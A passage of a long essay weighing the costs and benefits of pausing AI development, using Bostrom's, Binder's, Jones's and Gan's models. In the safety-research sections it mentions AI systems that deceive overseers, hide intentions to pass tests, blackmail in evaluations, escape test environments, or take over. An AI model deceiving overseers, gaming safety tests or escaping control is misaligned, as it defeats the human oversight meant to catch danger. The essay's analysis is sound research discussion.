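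Using the actual death rate makes the best wait much longer. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, it rises from eight months in the basic model to about 11 years. With a starting risk of 50%, it rises from about nine years to 20. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest depends a good deal on the basic model's simplified death rate.

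At the actual death rate, a one-year delay leads to at most 62 million deaths, while each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. So the delay saves lives if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The comparison also holds for years of life, because a person who dies during the delay loses the same chance of a very long life as a person who dies in a failed launch.

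The five-year pause in the earlier invented example reduced the total risk of catastrophe from 25.6% to 21.3%. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction saves about 340 million lives in expectation. But around 310 million people would die of ordinary causes during those five years, and superintelligence would have saved most of them if it had gone well. Counting these deaths, the pause saves only about 100 million lives. It is still worthwhile, but a slightly less productive pause would cause more deaths than it prevented.

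### Would superintelligence keep people alive?

The estimate of 62 million deaths a year assumes that superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths, including those from old age. Nobody has shown that this is possible. Bostrom calls a lifespan of 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The assumed lifespan makes little difference to how long it is best to wait. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years if people live for another 1,400 years and 9.1 years if they live for another million.

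Whether there is any radical life extension matters much more. If a successful launch gives people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the eight-month wait in Bostrom's table becomes almost 11 years, even with the model's inflated death rate. Someone who expects a superintelligence to provide excellent medical care but not to cure ageing therefore has much less reason to hurry.

Slow clinical trials and shortages of doctors wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If treatments took ten years to reach everyone, postponing superintelligence by one year would postpone every stage of their rollout by a year, so the delay would still cause about a year's worth of preventable deaths, only later. But some people might never get the treatments. Another reader asked Bostrom what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received them. Average life expectancy would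 then rise by less than five hours, which would hardly justify risking everyone's life.

Medicine may also advance without superintelligence, in which case a delay would lead to fewer deaths. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense, because the wait would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years does now. In a version of his model where the pause comes only after advanced AI exists, he cuts the death rate during the pause to 0.07% a year. For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate.

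But one critic pointed out that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He models the speed of safety research in great detail, but his main tables leave out any large improvement in ordinary medicine. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, some of the benefit might remain under a halt, since doctors and researchers could keep using existing models and perhaps some specialised AI.

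Other readers mentioned cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, many deaths during a delay would not be permanent. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that today's methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, but almost nobody signs up.

### What people want besides a longer life

A person-affecting view counts only existing people, but those people care about more than their own health and lifespan. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the paper leaves out ordinary wishes, such as for one's children to be happy, to live in a world one understands, and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that love for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, while love for parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that superintelligence might explain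 the world better than anyone can now. He accepted that the wish for humanity to continue needed separate treatment, which he had put off.

Concern for future generations could justify a much longer delay, even for people who are mostly selfish. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and would still expect to live for about another 1,000 years. The delay was at least four years for every combination of starting risk and safety progress in Bostrom's table.

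Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the paper's moral starting point "deeply sociopathic" because it treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone then alive. He argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they went on to live happy lives. He also thought that earlier generations would have gambled the whole future on tiny chances of immortality if they had reasoned this way. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people centuries away. Both are probably right about how people behave, since people can care much less about the distant future than about themselves and still care enough to wait a few years.

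Another exchange concerned how the deaths are distributed. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is just as bad as the certainty of killing 97% of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares about humanity's future should think the 97% chance of killing everyone is worse. Bostrom said he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He also thought there might be moral differences between killing people by lottery and letting a technology go ahead.

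Barnett, who opposes a pause partly because he wants faster medical progress, defended the paper. He wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including the forum's readers and their parents. He also rejects the view that enormous numbers of possible future people should outweigh everyone alive today. However, he admits that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low.

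One participant objected to the word "harm", arguing that if a scientist retires a year before finding a cure, the patients die of the disease, and it would be odd to say the scientist killed them. Barnett replied that a government that bans the research is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The comparison is reasonable if the ban serves no good purpose, but governments also stop doctors from using treatments that might kill other people. This dispute is about blame and doesn't change the number of deaths.

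### Consent

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and if it goes wrong, nobody else dies. A company that launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would have refused.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent in his paper. This is one of his main complaints, and he calls the omission a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks AI companies should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most people, if offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030, would think the person making the offer had lost their mind.

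Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He notes that the driver at least asks the passengers. But he doesn't think the individual consent used in medicine can simply be extended to the whole world, because if each person had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affected many people. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

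The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns that the risk would add up if companies accepted 2% for each new model. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). Bostrom's model avoids this problem because it contains a single launch, but real AI development involves many.

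A halt raises questions of consent too. Someone dying of cancer might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, and a halt takes that choice away. A vote could easily go against the old and ill, since most voters can wait longer. But a majority that votes for a halt can reverse its decision a few years later, when most of the people who lost the vote are still alive, whereas no one can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to require wider agreement for a launch than for a delay, though the deaths during the delay still matter.

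Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to help them choose. He also expects that whoever decides about superintelligence will probably use a far from ideal process.

### From the model to a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In his models, a single person could set the launch date, but in reality nobody controls it. Trying to change the date could also have side effects worse than launching at the wrong time. He still sums up the practical lesson as moving quickly towards advanced AI and perhaps pausing briefly before putting it into full use.

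On LessWrong he went further, saying he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one consideration among several, and in earlier papers he worked out what follows from the impersonal view. Examining one view at a time is normal in philosophy, but the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if future generations don't count.

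Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI and fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to do the same. Within days of the paper's release, Clark (2026) had already simplified its argument, heading a summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

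Bostrom's tables don't support that conclusion for everyone. For a reader who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom and puts the starting risk at 99%, the best delay in the basic model is 16 years if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and 36 years if it cuts the risk by 1% a year. If safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

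## Would a halt lower humanity's long-run risk?

On the impersonal view, the deaths during a delay are a small part of what is at stake, because extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed. This view can justify a very long delay, but only if humanity survives it, so the case for delay depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI.

### Astronomical waste

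In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10¹⁰ people, it would have room for 10²³. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

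Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though on these figures bringing technology forward by one second seems to do more good than almost any charity could. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or a delay of ten million years. A 30-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than three in a hundred million. Bostrom's advice to utilitarians was "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

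Other moral views can lead to the same conclusion if they hold that the value of good lives adds up, however many there are, and that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today. The conclusion also depends on future lives being worth living. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption about a civilisation that could settle galaxies, but some philosophers and campaigners expect a future with a great deal of suffering.

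None of this shows that a halt is wise. The argument gives enormous weight to any change in the chance of extinction, so if a halt raised that chance even slightly, the same reasoning would count against a halt.

### Dangers that don't wait

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that, besides war and pandemics, a world that halted AI could face new dangerous technologies before it had a superintelligence to help deal with them. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects the danger from sources other than AI to grow for this reason.

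Very little of humanity's long-run risk comes from nature. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Nearly all the danger comes from things people have made, which have existed too briefly to allow a reliable estimate of the risk.

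The best-known estimates of existential risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. For the following hundred years, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put AI at 1 in 10, and everything together at 1 in 6. Without AI, his figures come to about 8% for the century, or slightly under 0.1% a year. The economist Nicholas Stern had used 0.1% a year in his 2007 review of climate change.

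Ord's numbers were personal judgements, made before ChatGPT existed, and other people's estimates differ widely. In February 2026 Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), guessed that humanity had a 1 in 10 million chance of dying out in the next ten years. Even excluding AI, Ord's figures imply a risk tens of thousands of times greater, although he also counted disasters that some people would survive but from which humanity would never recover.

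If the chance of catastrophe from other causes is 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 1% over a ten-year halt and about 8% over the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. If the yearly danger never fell, a permanent halt would certainly end in catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would end in catastrophe.

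### When to stop waiting

A temporary halt is worthwhile if it makes AI safer by more than it exposes people to everything else. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simple model of this trade-off. Suppose other dangers have a yearly chance δ of ending humanity's prospects, and launching superintelligence has a chance *p* of doing so, which falls at a rate *r* as safety research continues. If a safe launch ends the other dangers, the chance of coming through both after waiting *t* years is

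e^(−δ*t*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting a little longer costs δ, the chance that another disaster strikes first. It also raises the chance of a safe launch, at a proportional rate of *rp*/(1 − *p*). The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

*p* = δ/(*r* + δ).

Suppose *p* starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year, people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 30 years. The next table shows how the result changes with δ. Launching at once would carry a 20% risk in every row.

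| Yearly danger from other causes (δ) | Launch risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| 0.25% | 2.4% | 21 years | 7.4% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 16.0% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 20% |

The last row uses an individual's yearly chance of dying in Bostrom's basic 2026 model. For someone who cares only about their own survival, dying of a heart attack is as final as extinction, and on these figures death from ordinary causes is 25 times as likely in any year as a catastrophe from causes other than AI. Changing δ from humanity's yearly danger to one person's is enough to reduce the wait from 30 years to nothing. (Bostrom's own formula gives eight months, mainly because it allows for some deaths after the launch.)

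Safety research doesn't have to be very productive for a delay to help. With a 20% launch risk and δ at 0.1%, some delay is worthwhile if the risk falls each year by more than about 0.4% of its current level. If it falls by 1% of that level a year, the best delay is 79 years. These rates are assumptions, and how fast extra time would actually reduce the risk has to be estimated separately.

As Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), existing AI models also add to δ because their state hazard continues during a pause. If those models had a 1% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe that a safe superintelligence would prevent, the total yearly risk would be 1.1%, and the best wait would fall from 30 years to seven. A long pause is therefore much safer if it begins before models become that dangerous.

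### Can faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about humanity's long-run survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and the world has to pass through a dangerous stretch before reaching safety. If that chance is 0.5% during the stretch, crossing it in 40 years carries an 18% total risk, while crossing it in 20 carries about 10%.

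In the model, *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the yearly danger at that level and *Ȧ* is the speed of progress. The total danger is the integral of δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* over all the levels the world passes through, and the chance of surviving forever is e raised to minus that total. Faster progress makes *Ȧ* larger, which reduces the total. If technology never becomes safe enough, the total is infinite at any ordinary speed. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, so bringing progress forward can't lower the chance of surviving forever.

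The argument also depends on some reason to expect technology to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because rich people will pay more for safety, since they have more to lose and extra spending matters less to them. In their main model, people at first accept new dangers in exchange for growth, then give up more and more of their income to reduce them. The danger therefore rises and then falls, as pollution has in some countries that became rich. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), describing an earlier version of this work by Aschenbrenner, explains that faster growth can make each year riskier but reduce the number of risky years.

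In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity can survive in the long run only if a number, *γ*, is above 1. This number measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so people eventually care much more about staying alive than about getting richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical value in economics.

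In their numerical example, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. The danger is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing all technology for ten years would lower it by a similar amount, because humanity would spend ten more years at today's level of danger. If superintelligence carried a separate risk, a ten-year freeze would have to cut that risk by about one percentage point to offset the danger of those extra years.

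A halt on frontier AI would also be narrower than a freeze on all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to speeding up all technology evenly, and they accept that it may be better to support vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens. They also give an example in which faster progress makes catastrophe certain, because protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and technology advances faster than they do. People who want a halt think this is happening with AI. However, if AI drives progress in every other field, halting it could also slow the development of vaccines and other protective technologies.

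The result is also weaker for step hazards. If each advance carries a fixed danger, speed makes no difference to the total. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each experiment, the total doubles even though the advances take half as long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy can sometimes reverse this, but they warn that their model exaggerates how easily people can guard against several dangers at once. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". Even if that is right for technology as a whole, the safest pace for the step to superintelligence could be different.

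Good policy is itself a hard condition to meet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the early version, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous weapons however rich they are. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model blamed the danger on consumption, when the worst risks probably come from technology. The newer version largely answers his objection by making technology a source of danger, but it still relies on governments to respond sensibly.

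Some commentators leave out these conditions. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the business writer Web Smith concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time", and *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it brings severe regulation sooner.

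### How much risk is wealth worth?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge growth by its effect on survival. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Jones shows that they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten in this case. With *γ* at 1, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should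 never start, because the multiple is already above the new threshold of five.

In a second model, people face one decision and one risk. With *γ* at 2, Jones finds that they should accept at most a 7% chance of extinction, even if AI would make everyone infinitely rich at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when *γ* is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones's limit rises to 30%, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra money does.

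Jones then discounts the future less. Without the medical benefits, the 7% limit falls to 3%, much as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest. The limit rises to 91% when the medical benefits are included, because a lower death rate would help every later generation and, in this model, also make the population grow faster. Those gains become very large when future people count for almost as much as present ones.

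Jones's 91% figure compares using AI now with never using it, so as an impersonal argument it counts against a permanent halt much more than a temporary one. If people halted AI for 30 years and then used it to halve the death rate, every generation after that would still get the longer lives. Someone who hardly discounts the future would therefore see very little loss in waiting. Jones writes that it may be best to delay while people can still reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

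Jones's models assume that a world without AI faces no danger of extinction, which makes halting look safer than it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include that danger, but their main model assumes that technology develops smoothly, with no single step that could destroy everyone.

### Would AI remove the other dangers?

The 30-year wait in the timing example depends on a safe superintelligence ending all the other dangers. Bostrom gives some reasons to think it would help, since it could advise leaders on the likely consequences of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

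If AI removed only half of the danger, the other half would threaten humanity with or without the launch, so only the half that AI removed would count against waiting. Halving δ for this reason, from 0.1% to 0.05%, lengthens the best wait from 30 years to 37.

Protection against pandemics is the easiest benefit to imagine, since better science should mean faster detection and better vaccines. A lower risk of war is harder to imagine, because the governments that received a superintelligence's advice would include ones threatening each other, and some might use the advice to plan an attack. Superintelligence would probably also speed up invention, so the unforeseen dangers that make up much of Ord's estimate could arrive sooner. If superintelligence increased these dangers overall, that would be a reason to wait longer before building it.

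People can also reduce some of these dangers during a halt, through arms control, better ventilation or monitoring sewage for new diseases. This lowers δ and makes a longer wait safer. At 0.1% a year, the dangers add only one or two percentage points of risk over a halt of ten or twenty years, even if AI would have removed all of them. They are therefore a fairly small objection to a halt of that length, but a serious one to a halt of many decades.

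### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett has a different objection to the impersonal case for delay. Bostrom's 2003 argument concerned disasters that end intelligent life on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. An asteroid could do that, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist afterwards, and Barnett thinks it would probably build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive, but the 10²³ future lives would still be lived, by different minds.

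He concludes that people should weigh the risk from AI against the lives it could save now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one.

Some disasters involving AI would leave no successor. In a reply to Barnett, Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could keep itself running without them. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop running.

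The successors might also be unable to experience anything, in which case their civilisation would contain no good lives. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could have moral value. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, answered that AI minds might be far stranger than Barnett assumes, and might have only brief flashes of experience or even feel mostly pain. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule this out.

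David Denkenberger objected more generally that Barnett's conclusion requires an AI civilisation to be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. With 10²³ lives at stake, even a tiny difference outweighs the eight billion people alive today. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone it, leaving humans in control for a brief time on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but he pointed out that even a small chance of keeping it permanently matters. If that chance is 1%, and an AI civilisation would be half as good as a human one, preventing the takeover is worth about 5 × 10²⁰ lives.

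Barnett's better reply to numbers like these is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Governments don't choose housing policy or go to war based on such predictions, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, thought some outcomes were easier to foresee than others. A person who had watched the first humans appear might not have predicted much about chimpanzees, but could have guessed that humans would come to dominate them. Unlike most effects of policy, extinction is also permanent. Even so, Barnett is right that Bostrom's figures can't settle the question without some view of what would replace us.

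Under the timing rule, the best wait depends heavily on that view. If an AI civilisation would be worth a fraction *f* of a human one, a failed launch loses only 1 − *f* of the future's value, so the rule applies to (1 − *f*) × *p* instead of *p*. With the same invented numbers as before, the best wait is 30 years if the replacement is worthless, 23 years if it is half as good as a human future and seven years if it is 90% as good. Launching at once is best only above about 95%. An impersonal case for hurrying that relies on replacement therefore needs a lot of confidence in the value of minds that don't yet exist.

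## When does extra time make AI safer?

A delay is worthwhile only if people use it to make AI safer. How much safer they can make it depends on *safety productivity*, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger from AI. Binder and Bostrom assume a rate, such as a 10% fall in the risk each year, but nobody has measured the real one. People who want a pause think safety researchers need more time, while some opponents think a pause would make the research worse.

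### Research without better models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety research depends on feedback. Researchers try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought they could already control quite well.

Belrose's evidence came from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory and ran small experiments. Belrose judged that this work achieved little and left the field with misleading ideas. According to *Pause For Thought*, Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom's 2014 book got some things right and described something like the direction later research took.

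The years before GPT-3 are a poor guide to a pause today, because researchers then had almost nothing to experiment on. During a pause, they could still study every model that existed when it began. In 2023 the best available model was GPT-4. By late 2026 the available models include ones that can carry out cyberattacks and have escaped from test environments, so there is much more dangerous behaviour to study. Belrose's objection therefore gets weaker the later a pause begins.

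Carlsmith thinks many arguments against restraint overlook how simple the case for it is. Safety research takes time, and if developers have too little of it before each new generation of AI, humanity could die out. AI systems could do much of the research, which would help a lot because human researchers are few and slow, but AI systems would need time too. He says people who admit a slowdown might be necessary for survival but still oppose one are in effect saying "our plan is to die".

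Supporters and opponents of a pause often agree more about its timing than about whether to pause. In the 2023 debate, some people proposed a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to work with. However, *Pause For Thought* points out that nobody may know when that moment has come.

### Do lessons carry over to stronger models?

Belrose took the good behaviour of chatbots as a sign that safety research was going well. Others replied that an AI might behave well towards people who have power over it while secretly pursuing different goals. If so, some of what looks like progress would disappear once the AI became powerful enough. Research done during a pause helps only if it still works on the models built afterwards.

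*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, shows that apparent progress on safety can mislead. One of the company's safety tests puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail somebody. Researchers trained models on similar dilemmas, and the models then misbehaved less on the test but not in separate automated audits. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

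Other training worked more broadly. Anthropic's researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about AIs acting admirably. Although this material looked very different from the test, the documents and stories together cut misbehaviour on the test by more than a factor of three. The researchers used models they already had, as they could during a pause. The results suggest that a pause would achieve more if researchers spent it learning why a method works rather than improving scores on familiar tests.

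*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar method, in which models were trained on documents about the intended behaviour before the usual training in how to behave. The method greatly reduced misbehaviour. But two models given identical later training could still adopt different values because they had first been trained on different documents, so a technique that works on one generation of AI may need testing again on the next.

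Neither project shows what happens as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares two models from one family that answer questions about pictures, the larger with about ten times as many parameters. "Language shortcuts", where a model relies on the wording and ignores the picture, fell from 27.5% of results in the smaller model to 4.7% in the larger. "Visual sycophancy", where a model tells users what they seem to want to hear, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. These shares add up to about 100% for each model, so the larger one didn't necessarily fail more often. But the mix of failures changed, and researchers who had studied only the smaller model might have worked on the wrong problem.

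*aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The method of safety training made more difference than size, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find better methods during a pause. However, models seemed to need a minimum size before they could learn complex safe behaviour. This partly supports Belrose, since researchers can't study that behaviour in models too small to have it.

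Most studies of model size and safety compare only two to five sizes or mix different model families, and many stop at 70 billion parameters, according to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. These studies can show that some lessons carry over between today's models and others don't, but nobody has been able to test whether any would carry over to superintelligence.

### A short pause at the end

If researchers learn most from the dangerous system itself, the best time to pause is after it is built but before it is fully deployed. Bostrom models this with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until an AI with human-level general ability is ready, and Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between then and its launch.

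He expects moderate safety progress in Phase 1, because researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will still apply to stronger ones. Phase 2 would begin with a "safety windfall", some weeks or months of very rapid progress, because researchers could examine the real system, look for ways it fails and have it help with the work. Progress would stay fast for about another year, slow to the Phase 1 rate for several years as the easier problems ran out, and then become very slow.

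An example with invented numbers shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose a system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if its developers launched it as soon as it was ready, and research before then removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. An extra year in Phase 1 would lower the risk to 18%. Now suppose that once the system exists, researchers can cut the risk by 30% in the first three months and by 25% a year after that. An extra year in Phase 2 would lower the risk to about 11%. If progress then slowed to 5% a year, another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point.

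Under a wide range of assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. When people can also choose the length of Phase 1, it is often best to shorten it and reach the windfall sooner. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, the system would normally be ready in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

Researchers can also use Phase 2 to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the researchers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. They should therefore launch early after several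 passes and wait longer after failures.

The windfall is plausible, but Bostrom gives reasons to expect it, not measurements. He also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail his tests, but a system that hides its intentions might pass every time. In his model, AI causes a catastrophe only at launch, so the finished system is harmless while researchers study it. In the 2023 debate, some people feared that an advanced AI could endanger humanity from inside a closed test environment. If they are right, pausing to study the finished system would be very dangerous, even though research is most useful then.

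### What a month of delay buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan counts the danger of waiting as well as the danger of moving forward. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, an estimate Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

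In the main example, an AI company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for research that makes AI more capable, and 5% for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very quickly. It rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months.

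The danger at any moment has this form:

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is how capable AI is, and *Ḟ* is how fast it is improving. *h* is the state hazard per month, and *k* is the step hazard, which adds nothing while development is stopped. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves both hazards. At the usual level of effort, a month of safety research reduces all later danger by 8.3%.

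Suppose the company stops for a month, continues its safety research and then resumes the same path. The month lowers the risk if

*mA* > *w*.

*A* is all the danger still ahead, *m* is the knowledge that a month of research adds, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model for a month. A month's delay reduces the total danger when it removes more future danger than the current model poses during that month. The table applies Gan's formulas at four dates. Danger here is a running total, and a total of 1.386 over the whole period means a 75% chance of catastrophe, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75.

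| Month when the company stops | Future danger that a month removes | Danger of standing still for a month | Does the month pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 15.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 | It breaks even |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | No |

At the start, research needs to remove only about 0.2% of later danger to justify a month's delay, because the models of that time are fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come. By month 17, the current model is very dangerous and there is less future danger to remove. If the company moves its capability research compute into safety during the pause, researchers learn about twice as fast, but even then pausing is no longer worthwhile after month 16.7.

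### Learning first

Gan then considers a government that promises to cap the danger at just under 5% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. The company could meet both limits by putting all its compute into safety research for a year and then following its original schedule, 12 months late.

Compute quadruples during that year, so the company can repeat its original progress with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and put the rest into safety. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

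At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the learn-first policy, it is 2% if safety research is as productive as in the main example, and 8% if research is only 69% as productive. That is the lowest productivity at which the policy stays under the ceiling.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main example, no policy can keep both promises. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. In the main example, each halving takes 2.9 months when all compute goes to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. At 57% of that productivity, it would take about 30 months, which is all the time available. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't settle whether some other policy would work.

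These inputs are judgements rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project guessed both the 75% and the 40% to which strict safety rules could lower it. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to produce that fall, so the figure of 8.3% a month depends on both guesses. Other estimates are much lower. Forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10% for extreme outcomes. If these lower estimates are right, there is much less danger for a pause to remove.

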